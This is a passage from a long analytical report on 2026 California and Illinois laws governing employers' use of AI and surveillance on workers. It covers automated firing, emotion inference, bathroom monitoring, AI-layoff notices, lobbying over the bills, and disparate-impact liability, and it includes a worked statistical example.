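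How much this matters will depend on how strictly courts interpret the word "ensure". A trucking company that uses dashboard cameras to detect rage in drivers, and asks enraged drivers to pull over, has a good claim to the exception. Kaiser could argue that scoring nurses' empathy protects patients because they disclose more symptoms to a nurse who sounds kind. That argument is weaker, especially if the scores go into performance reviews, because grading staff is a different purpose from preventing harm. Still, most hospitals, warehouses and transport companies could come up with some safety rationale, and the act does not require them to record it in advance.

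Even if a tool qualifies, SB 947 applies to how the employer uses the score. From July 2027, an employer that relies mainly on an emotion score to fire someone will need a human to corroborate the decision.

### Who can enforce it, and what legislators removed

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce AB 1883. They can seek a penalty of up to $500 per violation and ask a court for the other remedies available under SB 947. The act doesn't explain how to count violations. The California Nurses Association represents about 1,000 Kaiser call-center nurses. If Kaiser brought its tool back illegally, it could owe up to $500,000 if each nurse counted as one violation, and far more if each call did.

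Employees have no express right to sue. An earlier version gave them one, but amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed it, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The signed text still provides that "an employee", the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor may recover the penalty. An employee could cite that phrase as evidence of a right to sue, but the deletion is strong evidence against one. The phrase may be left over from the earlier version, or it may refer to money that an employee receives through another procedure. The most likely route for an employee is the Private Attorneys General Act, with the same limits as under SB 947.

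Legislators also removed most of the original bans. Earlier versions of the bill restricted facial recognition and barred inferences about traits such as religion, disability and veteran status, according to the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). In May, the bill still barred employers from using surveillance tools to infer that workers were engaging in legally protected activity, or to make inferences from the way they walk, according to the California Assembly's floor analysis, *AB 1883* (2026).

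SB 947 restores part of this by barring employers from using an automated decision system to infer protected status. But neither law clearly stops an employer from using cameras to identify who attends a union meeting, as long as it takes no action against the people identified. Federal labor law may still restrict that surveillance.

### AB 1331: bathrooms

AB 1331 bars employers from using any surveillance tool to monitor employees in a workplace bathroom, unless a court orders it. The ban applies to tools with or without AI, although the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored the bill, describes it as a ban on "any AI surveillance" in bathrooms. The ban does not cover smoke detectors, carbon monoxide detectors or automatic weapon-detection systems.

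California already prohibited employers from recording audio or video of employees in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms. The new law mainly extends this ban to other kinds of monitoring, such as location trackers and wearable sensors. It also gives employees a right to leave such devices behind when they enter a bathroom, except when the law requires the employees to remain available during breaks.

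*AB 1331*, as posted on GovBuddy (2026), contains two exceptions for devices that employees carry into the bathroom. An employer does not violate the act if an employee voluntarily brings a device in. An employer may also require employees to keep a badge or personal alarm on them for identification, for safety or to open a locked bathroom. The required device must not detect or record audio or video, and it must not have AI physically embedded in it or attached to it. These limits allow a simple door badge but rule out a company phone with a microphone.

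A more important exception lets employers check surveillance tools for the "one-time entry and exit" of bathrooms. This probably means that an employer can record when someone enters and leaves, although the wording "one-time" is odd. A warehouse could then add up a picker's bathroom minutes and include them in her productivity score. According to the California Senate's *AB 1331*, a committee analysis, the 2025 version barred employers from collecting data on how often workers used the protected areas, which would have made this much harder. Even without badge data, the gaps in a picker's scanning record would show roughly how long she was away.

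The final version of AB 1331 covers only bathrooms, while the 2025 version also covered locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias. Locker and changing rooms are still protected from audio and video recording, but the bill does not stop an employer from tracking workers' conversations or location in a breakroom.

As with AB 1883, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, the penalty is up to $500 per violation, and employees have no express right to sue. The act also has a similar exemption for aircraft development and defense work.

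### SB 951: layoffs caused by AI

SB 947 governs how an employer chooses whom to fire, and SB 951 concerns the reason for the job cuts. A bank that replaces 60 of its 100 support agents with a chatbot, and uses software scores to choose which 60 to fire, may have duties under both.

SB 951 amends Cal-WARN, California's version of the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Cal-WARN requires a covered employer to give 60 days' written notice before it closes a site, moves it 100 miles or more away, or lays off at least 50 employees there within 30 days. The notice goes to the affected employees, the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) and local officials. Cal-WARN applies to industrial or commercial sites that have employed 75 or more people in the past year. It does not cover seasonal jobs or certain project-based jobs in fields like film and construction.

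SB 951 leaves these thresholds and the 60 days unchanged, and adds information to the notice. The text, on GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), applies when AI or other automated technology that replaces or automates jobs causes the layoff, closure or relocation "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must then put the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. It must also give:

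- the number, occupations and work locations of the layoffs that are substantially due to automation
- the job functions that the technology will take over
- the category or type of technology

The bank would have to report that it was cutting 60 support jobs because a chatbot would answer customers' account questions, but it would not have to name the product or its vendor. If it cut only 45 jobs, it would not have to give notice. It could also cut 45 jobs at each of three large call centers, 135 in total, without giving notice, because Cal-WARN counts layoffs at each site separately.

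The act does not define "substantial part". If the bank would have cut 40 of the 60 jobs anyway because it was losing customers, automation caused a third of the layoff, and the bank's lawyers could argue either that this is a substantial part or that it is not. A software company that fires 200 salespeople to pay for more computing power is also cutting jobs because of AI, but it has no duty to disclose this unless AI or other technology is also replacing the salespeople.

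Cal-WARN already imposes a civil penalty of up to $500 a day on employers that fail to give the required notice. SB 951 adds no separate penalty for omitting the AI information or getting it wrong. The state could argue that an incomplete notice counts as a failure to give notice, but an employer that warned everyone on time would have a reasonable defense.

The EDD must publish a summary of the technology notices it receives and a quarterly statewide summary. The California Assembly's privacy committee wrote that policymakers lacked reliable data on when and how automation contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. The quarterly summaries cover only layoffs large enough to require a notice, not hiring freezes.

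*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article, gives July 2027 as the start date for SB 951. The statute contains no such date, and Giella may have confused SB 951 with SB 947. Employers planning layoffs for early 2027 should assume the new requirements apply.

### What SB 951 lost on the way

The version that Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced in February would have created a separate law with much stronger rights, but legislators cut it back, as the digests in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show.

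| | February version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Size of job cuts | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 employees in 30 days, at a site with 75 or more people |
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days |
| Rights to other jobs | First bid on other positions, at employers with more than 100 workers | None |
| Protection during the notice period | Ban on discharging affected workers, at the same employers | None |
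| Reduced hiring because of AI | Notice to the state and local bodies | State report by January 1, 2028 |
| Remedies | Up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, plus $500 a day | No new remedies beyond Cal-WARN's |

Ogletree, a law firm that represents employers, called the February threshold "notably low". It would have covered many small employers that never send WARN notices. The EDD expected even the April version to cost $1.8 million at first and at least $400,000 a year afterwards, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026).

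The loss of the hiring notice may matter most, because an employer can automate a department without laying anyone off by leaving each job vacant when someone quits. Until the last amendments, the bill required employers to tell the EDD when AI led them to permanently stop hiring for an occupation. The signed law instead directs the EDD to study the subject. The EDD's report must include at least one of four listed items. Recommendations for a public notice requirement are one of them, but the EDD could comply by just summarizing existing research.

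Some summaries do not reflect these changes. GovBuddy's introduction to the signed law still describes 90 days' notice and a right of first bid.

### New York, Connecticut and the missing notices

California was not the first state to seek disclosure of AI-related layoffs, although the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents the state's new worker protections as the first in the nation. New York's labor department updated its WARN process in 2025 to ask employers whether layoffs were related to AI. Connecticut's governor signed a disclosure requirement in June 2026, and it took effect in October. According to Giella, employers there must report in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or another technological change.

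Only New York has a track record, and it is poor. On December 3, 2026, Giella reported that no New York WARN notice had cited AI since the change.

AI's effects on jobs in New York could come through slower hiring, or through cuts too small to require a notice, rather than through large layoffs. This could explain a low count, but a count of zero is harder to believe. If the state received 300 notices, and each had an independent 1% chance of having AI as a real cause, there would be only about a 5% chance that none did (0.99³⁰⁰).

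Employers cite AI as a reason for layoffs quite often in other settings. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which tracks job cuts across the US, counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all the cuts it counted.

Companies may be exaggerating AI's role in these layoffs. An executive would often rather tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient than admit that it hired too many people or lost customers. If this explanation is right, the New York notices are more accurate than the announcements.

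The other possibility is that employers are leaving real AI layoffs off the notices. A company that cites AI on a state form risks bad press and angry employees, and gets nothing in return. It may also be unsure what the question means. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney who runs the HR company Guardian HR, told Giella that the checkbox will be of little use until employers get specific guidance on what counts and whether they must answer.

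All of these explanations are probably partly right, but underreporting seems hard to rule out. Even if most of the AI layoffs in Challenger's count were exaggerated, the rest would be enough that New York should have received at least a few notices.

SB 951 should work somewhat better than New York's question because it makes disclosure mandatory, defines AI and requires details about the jobs, which gives employers clear requirements to follow. But an employer that decides automation was not a substantial cause can send an ordinary notice that doesn't mention it, and readers couldn't tell whether the employer had considered the question. Connecticut's approach seems better on this point, because employers must report either way whether AI was involved. A false "no" would be easier to challenge if the company had just told its shareholders that AI was replacing those workers.

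Congress is considering a national version. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. According to Giella, the bill would require private companies and federal agencies to report layoffs connected to AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. House members from both parties introduced their own version in June 2026.

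## How unions and business groups fought over the California laws

California's unions needed two attempts to get a law on automated firing. Senator McNerney introduced the first bill, SB 7, in December 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025. Newsom signed the second, SB 947, less than a year later. By then legislators had removed most of the provisions employers disliked in SB 7, including some that Newsom's published objections did not cover.

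### SB 7 and the veto

The version of SB 7 that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), would have covered software that helped decide pay, schedules, tasks and training, as well as firing. An employer would have had to notify affected workers in writing at least 30 days before it first used an automated decision system (ADS) for such decisions. The bill required the notice to describe the data the system would use, name its maker and state any quota it set. It also required employers to keep an up-to-date list of their systems and tell job applicants if they used one in hiring.

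SB 7 already had SB 947's central rule on discipline and firing. It barred employers from relying solely on an ADS and required a human to review any decision that relied primarily on one. The bill also protected independent contractors, so it would have applied when a delivery app deactivated a courier. It also barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or primary input to an ADS that made decisions about workers.

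Legislators had already weakened the bill by then. The mid-2025 version let workers or their representatives enforce the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7*. The August version still imposed appeal requirements on employers, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025). The final text included neither the enforcement right nor the appeal requirements.

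Both sides then wrote to Governor Newsom. Choi (2025), a Republican state senator, asked for a veto because the bill covered low-risk tools and independent contractors, and because unions could waive it in their contracts. A coalition urged Newsom to sign in a letter posted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2025). The coalition argued that the bill banned no technology and only put a human in charge of the decisions that affect workers most.

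Newsom made three objections in his veto message. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) reprints the first two. He said the vetoed bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", and that its restrictions were too broad. For example, he said the clause on customer ratings took away a potentially valuable way to reward good employees. Finally, the state's privacy agency had just written its own rules on automated decisions, and Newsom wanted to see how well they worked first.

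The objection to the notices was fair. A café that used software to suggest shifts would have had to send every affected employee a written notice, even if nobody lost a job or pay because of it. The objection about ratings was weaker. SB 7 would still have let a manager read customer reviews and give a bonus to a waiter whom customers praised, and it would have let software use ratings alongside more important data. BenefitsPRO (2025), a trade publication on employee benefits, overstated the clause by describing it as a ban on using customer ratings to reward employees.

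The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto and said business leaders were ready to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach" (CalChamber, 2025). It later led the opposition to SB 947.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

Senator Jerry McNerney brought the bill back in early 2026 as SB 947. The new version dropped the advance notices and the notice to job applicants, but in other ways it was stronger than SB 7, the bill Newsom had vetoed. It would ban systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do, according to his office's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, while SB 7 had no general ban of that kind when it passed. By early June, SB 947 also let workers and their unions sue and restricted the use of personal data to set pay, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026).

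| | SB 7 as passed, September 2025 | SB 947 in early June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | Required | None | None |
| Notice to job applicants | Required | None | None |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Predicting workers' behavior | No general ban | Banned for employment decisions | No general ban |
| Human check | Review of the output and any other relevant information | Independent investigation | Corroboration from the system's own data or other evidence |
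| Output that fails the check | No rule | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
| Access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy, plus the output, the evidence and the vendor's name | Description |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Lawsuits by workers | No express right | Allowed | No express right |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce | Must enforce | May enforce |

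Legislators made most of the cuts in two rounds. The June 16 amendments removed the clause on customer ratings, the limits on pay-setting and the right to sue. After the privacy committee's hearing on June 23, legislators removed the coverage of contractors and the ban on predicting behavior. The bill's version history shows that they also replaced the copy of a worker's data with a description, delayed the duties until July 2027 and made enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional.

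The change on customer ratings, which the privacy committee presented as a direct answer to the veto, gives employers a lot of freedom. Both bills let a human reviewer consider relevant online customer reviews as evidence. But under the signed text, a hotel can also let software flag a receptionist for firing based mainly on guest ratings, and the reviewer can then use the same ratings to corroborate the flag. The act doesn't require the reviewer to find out whether guests marked her down for something outside her control, such as a broken elevator.

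The ban on predicting behavior had a different history. Newsom's objections did not concern prediction, and legislators removed a clause that SB 947 itself had added. The June version would have banned a manager from denying an employee training courses because software predicted that she would probably quit within a year, but the signed act allows it. The signed act keeps only a narrow rule about workers who exercise their legal rights. SB 7 would have barred an employer from using an ADS to "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action against" them, so identifying them would have been enough for a violation. The signed act requires both a prediction and an adverse action for a violation.

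The unions gained some provisions that SB 7 lacked. An employer may not use an output that fails the human check, the burden of proof falls mostly on the employer, and the $500 penalty explicitly applies to each violation. These provisions concern decisions to discipline or fire, or the consequences of getting them wrong, which fits Newsom's request for a law aimed at specific misuse.

Newsom's third objection still applied when he signed SB 947 in September 2026. The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions would not bind employers until January 2027, so there was almost nothing to assess yet.

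### The votes

SB 947 passed the Senate 29 to 9, and the Assembly's labor committee approved it 5 to 1 in June. LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) lists further Assembly committee votes of 8 to 3 on June 30 and 10 to 4 on August 13. The full Assembly passed it 53 to 14 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 28 to 10 the next day. LegiScan's roll call gives that last vote as 29 to 10, but the official record of the bill's actions lists it as 28 to 10.

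Legislators probably made the cuts to avoid a veto rather than to win votes in the legislature. SB 7 had passed the Senate 27 to 10 in June 2025, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 7* (2025), and SB 947 got two more votes there while it still covered contractors. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, and California's legislature almost never tries.

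### Labor's case

The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters co-sponsored SB 947, which in California means they promoted the bill and helped shape it. Their coalition argued that employers have always tried to get more work for less money, but that software lets them do it faster, on a larger scale and in secret. It cited Amazon warehouses, where speed quotas set by algorithms led workers to skip bathroom breaks and safety measures. SB 947 only requires a human check before a worker flagged by the software for missing a quota loses her job, and does not limit the quotas themselves.

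McNerney gave the labor committee three cases of people whom automated systems had harmed. They are good evidence that the problem is real, but the final act would do little for most of them:

- A software developer in California lost his job because of an error in a system's data. The system shut him out of his office and his workstation without any human involvement, and he missed three weeks of work without pay before the company resolved it. The act would help an employee in this position if the system counts as an ADS. The employer could argue that it was an identity and access management tool, which the definition excludes.
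- Uber Eats suspended a driver after facial recognition software failed, and later settled his claim that the software was racially biased. The act does not cover independent contractors.
- Nurses who found shifts through gig apps such as ShiftKey received different pay for equal qualifications because an algorithm set their wages. The act has no rules on setting pay, and many gig nurses are contractors.

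Labor groups have also overstated what they won. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, an advocacy group that backed the bills, told Merchant that the new laws ensure workers can't be "replaced without a safety net". SB 951, the only one of the laws about layoffs, just adds information to an existing notice.

### Labor's leverage

Newsom was also likely to want the unions' support for a presidential campaign. He leaves office in January 2027, and many people expect him to run in 2028. In February 2026, the presidents of the national AFL-CIO and the California federation held a press conference near the state capitol. The nonprofit newsroom CalMatters reported that the heads of five other state federations joined them, including those of Iowa, Georgia and North Carolina. Iowa has traditionally voted early in presidential primaries, and Georgia and North Carolina wanted to vote earlier. Bloomberg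 Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reported their message that Newsom would have to be tougher on the technology industry if he wanted their support.

Newsom also faced pressure from business. San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI* noted that Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had set up political committees to support pro-AI candidates. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, told students that she would not want to be the governor who caused a recession, especially if she might run for federal office. In response to the unions, a spokesperson for Newsom said the governor had already led California to the country's most pro-worker approach to AI.

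By September, nine AI bills that the unions wanted were on Newsom's desk. In a letter to him, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called them "a floor" for protecting workers. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven and vetoed two. Those he signed included SB 947, the laws on emotion tracking and bathroom surveillance, and AB 1979, which keeps decisions about patients' care with licensed professionals.

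Newsom vetoed two health care bills. SB 903 would have prohibited replacing mental health workers with AI, and AB 2575 would have protected health workers from retaliation if they refused to follow an AI system's recommendation. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, told Johnson that the signings were "a big win for us" but that she was unhappy about the vetoes. Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members.

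Lost Coast Outpost still has an earlier version of Johnson's article online, titled *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). Its headline is less favorable because that version came out before Newsom had announced all of his decisions.

It is hard to say how much the threat mattered. Newsom signed a much narrower bill than the one he had vetoed, and he might have done so even without an election ahead. But SB 947 met only two of his three objections, and he could easily have vetoed it again by saying the state should wait for the privacy agency's rules, which suggests that politics had some influence. The unions have not yet rewarded him for signing, and an AFL-CIO spokesperson told Johnson that it was too soon to discuss an endorsement. ABC News reported that Newsom told reporters at the signing that the moment to decide on a run "will arrive when it arrives".

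Shuler said the bills passed despite "millions of dollars spent to defeat them", and Gordon made a similar claim. Both supported the bills, and neither gave a total or a breakdown of the spending.

### The business case

About 50 organizations had registered opposition to SB 947 by late June. They included Uber, Lyft and TechNet, a technology trade group, but also winegrape growers, cinemas, school administrators and the League of California Cities. Many had little to do with the technology industry and opposed the bill as employers. The bill would also apply to the public bodies among them.

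Business groups most often argued that SB 947 would burden harmless software. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) said the bill targeted "low-risk applications". The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the HR software company Workday, wrote to McNerney on August 25 that the bill's definition of an automated decision system could capture conventional analytics tools. It also objected that the bill does not define when a system "materially impacts" someone.

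BSA is right that the definition is broad, but the definition matters much less than it did in SB 7. Under the signed act, the café's scheduling software is subject only to the outright bans and doesn't trigger notice, human review or record-keeping. A simple program that counts late arrivals does trigger human review if a manager fires someone based mainly on its output, but losing a job isn't a low-risk outcome for the employee, however simple the program.

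Second, the Chamber's coalition said the bill would "drive up costs for consumers and employers", but the passages that the Assembly committees reprinted contain no estimate. The signed act requires a review, a notice and a description of the employee's data, all of which take staff time. If a warehouse fired 100 people a year mainly because software flagged them, and each case took two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, that would cost $12,000 a year, plus the cost of writing a standard notice and training the managers. A company that already reads the file before firing someone would spend less. SB 7's advance notices and list of systems would have cost more, but SB 947 requires neither.

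SHRM's *California Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Talking Points* warned that the bill could require "extensive documentation". The signed act does not require this, but SHRM has a point, because the burden of proof gives employers a reason to keep records. A well-run HR department would want most of these records if a fired employee sued for any other reason.

The Chamber's coalition also predicted that "any misstep would lead to costly litigation for even the smallest of employers". This was a reasonable fear in early June, when a worker or union could have sued for damages. The amendments of June 16 removed that right, and BSA thanked McNerney for the change in its August letter. The remaining risk comes mainly from the Private Attorneys General Act, which may let employees sue for the $500 penalties. Such a case could be expensive for a large employer that skips hundreds of reviews,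 but a lawyer would have little to gain from suing a restaurant over one mistake.

Some opponents seem to have been arguing against older drafts. On September 4, the Farm Bureau said AB 1883 would severely restrain productivity monitoring and let employees sue. But the final bill is mainly about inferring emotions and collecting neural data, and amendments had removed the express right to sue.

BSA's argument about duplicated rules was the most careful. California's civil rights and privacy agencies had each already issued regulations on automated decisions at work, and the legislature was considering AB 1018, a broader bill on automated decisions in many fields. BSA said that both sets of regulations, AB 1018 and the bill under debate could all apply to a single firing, with different definitions and different standards for human involvement.

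BSA also pointed to the privacy agency's decision to narrow its own rules. Early drafts covered software whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. The agency limited the rules to decisions made without real human involvement, partly to make them simpler for businesses. It kept that limit after commenters warned that employers could escape the rules by adding a reviewer in name only. In BSA's view, SB 947 reopened the question of which decisions to cover before anyone could see how the agency's rules worked, using the undefined phrase "primarily relies upon".

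The complaint about "primarily" is correct. The complaint about duplication is less convincing, because BSA also says that SB 947 goes beyond the privacy rules. The privacy agency deliberately left out decisions in which a human has the final say but relies heavily on a score, and SB 947 covers them. Civil rights law also applies to those decisions, but only to discrimination.

The privacy agency's test for human involvement is stricter than SB 947's, so an employer could pass SB 947's test and still be subject to the privacy rules. A large company would do best to train its reviewers to meet the stricter standard in both cases.

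The business groups failed to stop SB 947 from passing, but they won most of the arguments about its text. In June the Chamber's coalition said it appreciated concerns about firing based solely on automated tools, but that the bill was "not tailored to those scenarios". The signed act mostly deals with those situations. BSA still opposed the bill in late August, after nearly all of the cuts to it.

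### The cost to the state

The Department of Industrial Relations, which includes the Labor Commissioner's office, had not yet estimated its costs when the Senate Appropriations Committee considered the bill in May. Based on similar legislation, the committee expected those costs to be at least millions of dollars a year. It also warned that the bill would mean more work for the courts, where a courtroom costs about $10,500 to run for an eight-hour day, but it could not predict how many cases there would be.

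The estimate is for an earlier version of the bill, which covered contractors, let workers sue and required the Labor Commissioner to enforce it. The signed act should cost less, especially for the courts. But some of the savings may come from weaker enforcement, since a commissioner with a small budget can now choose to spend it on wage theft cases instead. Penalties are unlikely to pay for enforcement, because the state would have to collect on 4,000 violations in a year to raise $2 million.

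### Critics who wanted more, and what comes next

The bill's own sponsor thinks it is too weak. "It should be a stronger bill," Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said on the day Newsom signed it. Johnson's early article reported that the bill had lost an appeals process, the right to sue and coverage of contractors. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the package a breakthrough but said there was "much more to be done".

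The right to appeal a firing is probably the worst loss for employees. An employee often knows why a number is wrong, and an appeal would have let her explain it to someone who could reverse the firing. The right to sue would have mattered more to employees whose companies ignore the law.

Even so, Gonzalez had reason to accept the bill. An employer that fires people automatically now violates a clear rule, and unions can ask later legislatures to strengthen the statute instead of starting again. Other states may also copy it. In the California Federation of Labor Unions press release about the signing, Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts labor federation and co-chairs a national AI task force with Gonzalez, said it was time for her state to act.

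On September 3, the employers' law firm CDF Labor Law predicted that Newsom would sign SB 947 and told employers to assess their existing systems right away. At the signing, Newsom left open the possibility of calling legislators back for a special session on AI. The duties begin in July 2027 under his successor, whose administration will decide how much of the Labor Commissioner's time to spend on them.

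## Illinois: liability for biased AI and the Civil Rights Safeguard Act

Illinois regulates the results of an employer's decisions, while California's SB 947 regulates how an employer decides to fire someone. An Illinois employer may let software reject applicants or choose whom to fire with no human involved, but the employer can be liable if the software puts a protected class at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody intended that.

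Two Illinois statutes create liability for biased AI. HB 3773, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2024, applies only to AI and has been in force since January 1, 2026. SB 3777, the Civil Rights Safeguard Act, which he signed on July 31, 2026, applies to all employment practices, whether or not they use software.

### HB 3773: the ban on discriminatory AI

HB 3773, which the Illinois General Assembly enacted as *Public Act 103-0804*, bars employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on the basis of a protected class. The ban covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline, discharge and the terms of employment, so it includes pay and schedules, which SB 947's review requirement leaves out. It applies to anyone who employs at least one person in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year.

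The law defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A résumé screener that learned from past hires clearly qualifies. A program that flags any employee with six late arrivals for termination probably doesn't, because it applies a fixed rule and infers nothing. California's broader definition probably covers that program.

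HB 3773's ban on discriminatory AI covers hiring but protects "employees", a term defined to include people who work for pay and applicants for apprenticeships, but not ordinary job applicants. An employer could argue that a rejected applicant therefore has no claim. A court would probably disagree, because the ban would otherwise apply to very little in recruitment.

The law also bars employers from using zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes". Chicago's neighborhoods are heavily segregated by race, so software that favors certain zip codes can exclude Black applicants without using data on race. Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell, presents zip codes as an example of discriminatory AI. But the clause is separate in the statute and doesn't mention AI, so it probably also applies to a recruiter who sorts applications by hand. The meaning of "as a proxy" is less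 clear. A shop that prefers applicants who live nearby could say it used zip codes to estimate commutes, not race.

HB 3773 contains no express defense for employers, even those that had a good business reason for using a tool with a discriminatory effect. Employers will argue that the word "discrimination" implies the usual defense from federal law. Courts would probably accept this argument, but the legislature didn't settle the question.

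### The federal retreat

Illinois passed SB 3777 largely because federal agencies had stopped enforcing the same rule on disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, in 1991. The agencies stopped after President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 in April 2025.

According to *Illinois Enacts Laws Codifying Disparate Impact and Requiring Jury Duty Pay* (Christlieb, Topic and colleagues, 2026), the EEOC then asked the Justice Department whether disparate impact liability under Title VII was constitutional. The department replied that liability based only on effects, with no evidence of intent, was constitutionally problematic. The EEOC has since declined to investigate disparate impact charges and has dropped several lawsuits or parts of them. Gail Eisenberg, who leads the Illinois branch of the National Employment Lawyers Association,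 told the Windy City Times that its members had picked up some of the abandoned cases.

Applicants can still sue under Title VII, but they have lost an agency that could investigate for free. That loss is serious when the evidence is an employer's data on hundreds of other people, because an applicant knows only that the company rejected her and can't see that its software also rejected most of the other women.

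Illinois may also lose some relevant federal data, because the EEOC proposed in 2026 to end the rule that makes large employers report the demographic makeup of their workforces. Illinois investigators use these reports, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition Opposing Trump Administration’s Proposal to Eliminate Collection* (2026). The reports cover people who got jobs, so they wouldn't show whom a screening tool had rejected, but they can help investigators decide which companies to examine more closely.

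Barnes & Thornburg's *Disparate Impact, Divergent Paths* lists California, New York and New Jersey as other states that had already put disparate impact into their own law.

### What SB 3777 adds

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0744* (SB 3777) makes it a civil rights violation to use "criteria or methods" in employment that have the effect of subjecting people to discrimination. These include practices, policies and groups of either. The act also covers lending, credit cards and public accommodations. It never mentions AI, but Baran (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Civil Rights Safeguard Act*, tells employers to expect scrutiny of algorithmic decision tools, background checks and attendance rules.

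The most useful change for AI cases is that a worker no longer has to prove that the software was AI. The program that counts late arrivals, a spreadsheet formula and a cutoff score that a manager picked are all methods. A worker can also challenge a group of practices together. Suppose a tool ranks applicants, a recruiter reads only the top 50, and a manager then rejects anyone with a gap in their résumé. If the claim covered only the tool, the employer could blame the recruiter or the manager for the result, but that excuse is much weaker when the claim covers the whole process.

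SB 3777 protects "individuals", which clearly includes job applicants. Its protected classes go beyond the usual list to include family responsibilities, work authorization status, arrest record and conviction record. People who left work to care for children or sick parents could challenge a tool that marks down applicants for time out of work.

Of the act's additions, conviction records worry employers most. Christlieb and colleagues, lawyers at the employers' firm Littler, point out that a criminal background check will often disproportionately affect people with criminal records, because it looks for those records. Employers would have to rely on the act's defense almost every time someone challenged a check.

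The Civil Rights Safeguard Act has a drafting flaw. The Human Rights Act limits the term "civil rights violation" to acts described in a list of sections, and legislators forgot to add the new employment section to the list. An employer could therefore argue that breaking the new section is not a civil rights violation. This argument should fail, because the conduct is a civil rights violation under the express wording of the new section. The definition of unlawful discrimination used in the older sections also now covers discrimination "whether by purpose or effect".

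The official text of SB3777 and the bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB3777* (2026) give a starting date of June 1, 2027. Many summaries give the wrong date. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Illinois General Assembly Approves SB3777 to Preserve and Strengthen Civil Rights Protections* (2026), Baran and the Windy City Times all give January 1, 2027. The confusion probably comes from the timing of the final votes. The roll-call sheets are dated May 31, but the official history records the votes on June 1. Under the Illinois constitution, a bill that passes after May 31 normally can't take effect before June 1 of the next year.

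An applicant rejected by a tool in March 2027 will therefore have to rely on HB 3773 or federal law. The mistake does not harm employers, because they will be ready five months early.

### A screening tool in numbers

A hypothetical warehouse company near Chicago uses an AI tool to screen applications. The tool was trained on the records of past employees who stayed at least a year, and it weights a short commute heavily. It advances 60 of 200 white applicants (30%) and 18 of 100 Black applicants (18%).

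The ratio of the two rates is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths guideline, a federal rule of thumb. If the tool had advanced 24 Black applicants instead of 18, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

The ratio alone can't show whether the gap is due to chance. A two-proportion test does this by asking how large a gap would be likely if the tool really treated both groups alike. Overall, the tool advanced 78 of 300 applicants, or 26%. If 26% were the true rate for both groups, the standard error of the difference between them would be

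√(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.054

The actual difference is 0.12, so z = 0.12 / 0.054 ≈ 2.2. A gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. Courts in discrimination cases often look for a gap of about two standard errors, so the applicants have a reasonable but not overwhelming statistical case.

The two measures can give conflicting results. If the company had half as many applicants and the same pass rates, the ratio would still be 0.6, but z would fall to about 1.6, which is weak evidence. If a national retailer's tool advanced 3,000 of 10,000 white applicants and 2,700 of 10,000 Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.9, well above the guideline, but z would be about 4.7, so the gap, though small, would almost certainly not be due to chance.

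Neither Illinois statute sets a threshold or specifies a test, so an employer that treats 0.8 as a safe harbor is taking a risk, particularly if it screens many people.

### The employer's defense and the applicant's answer

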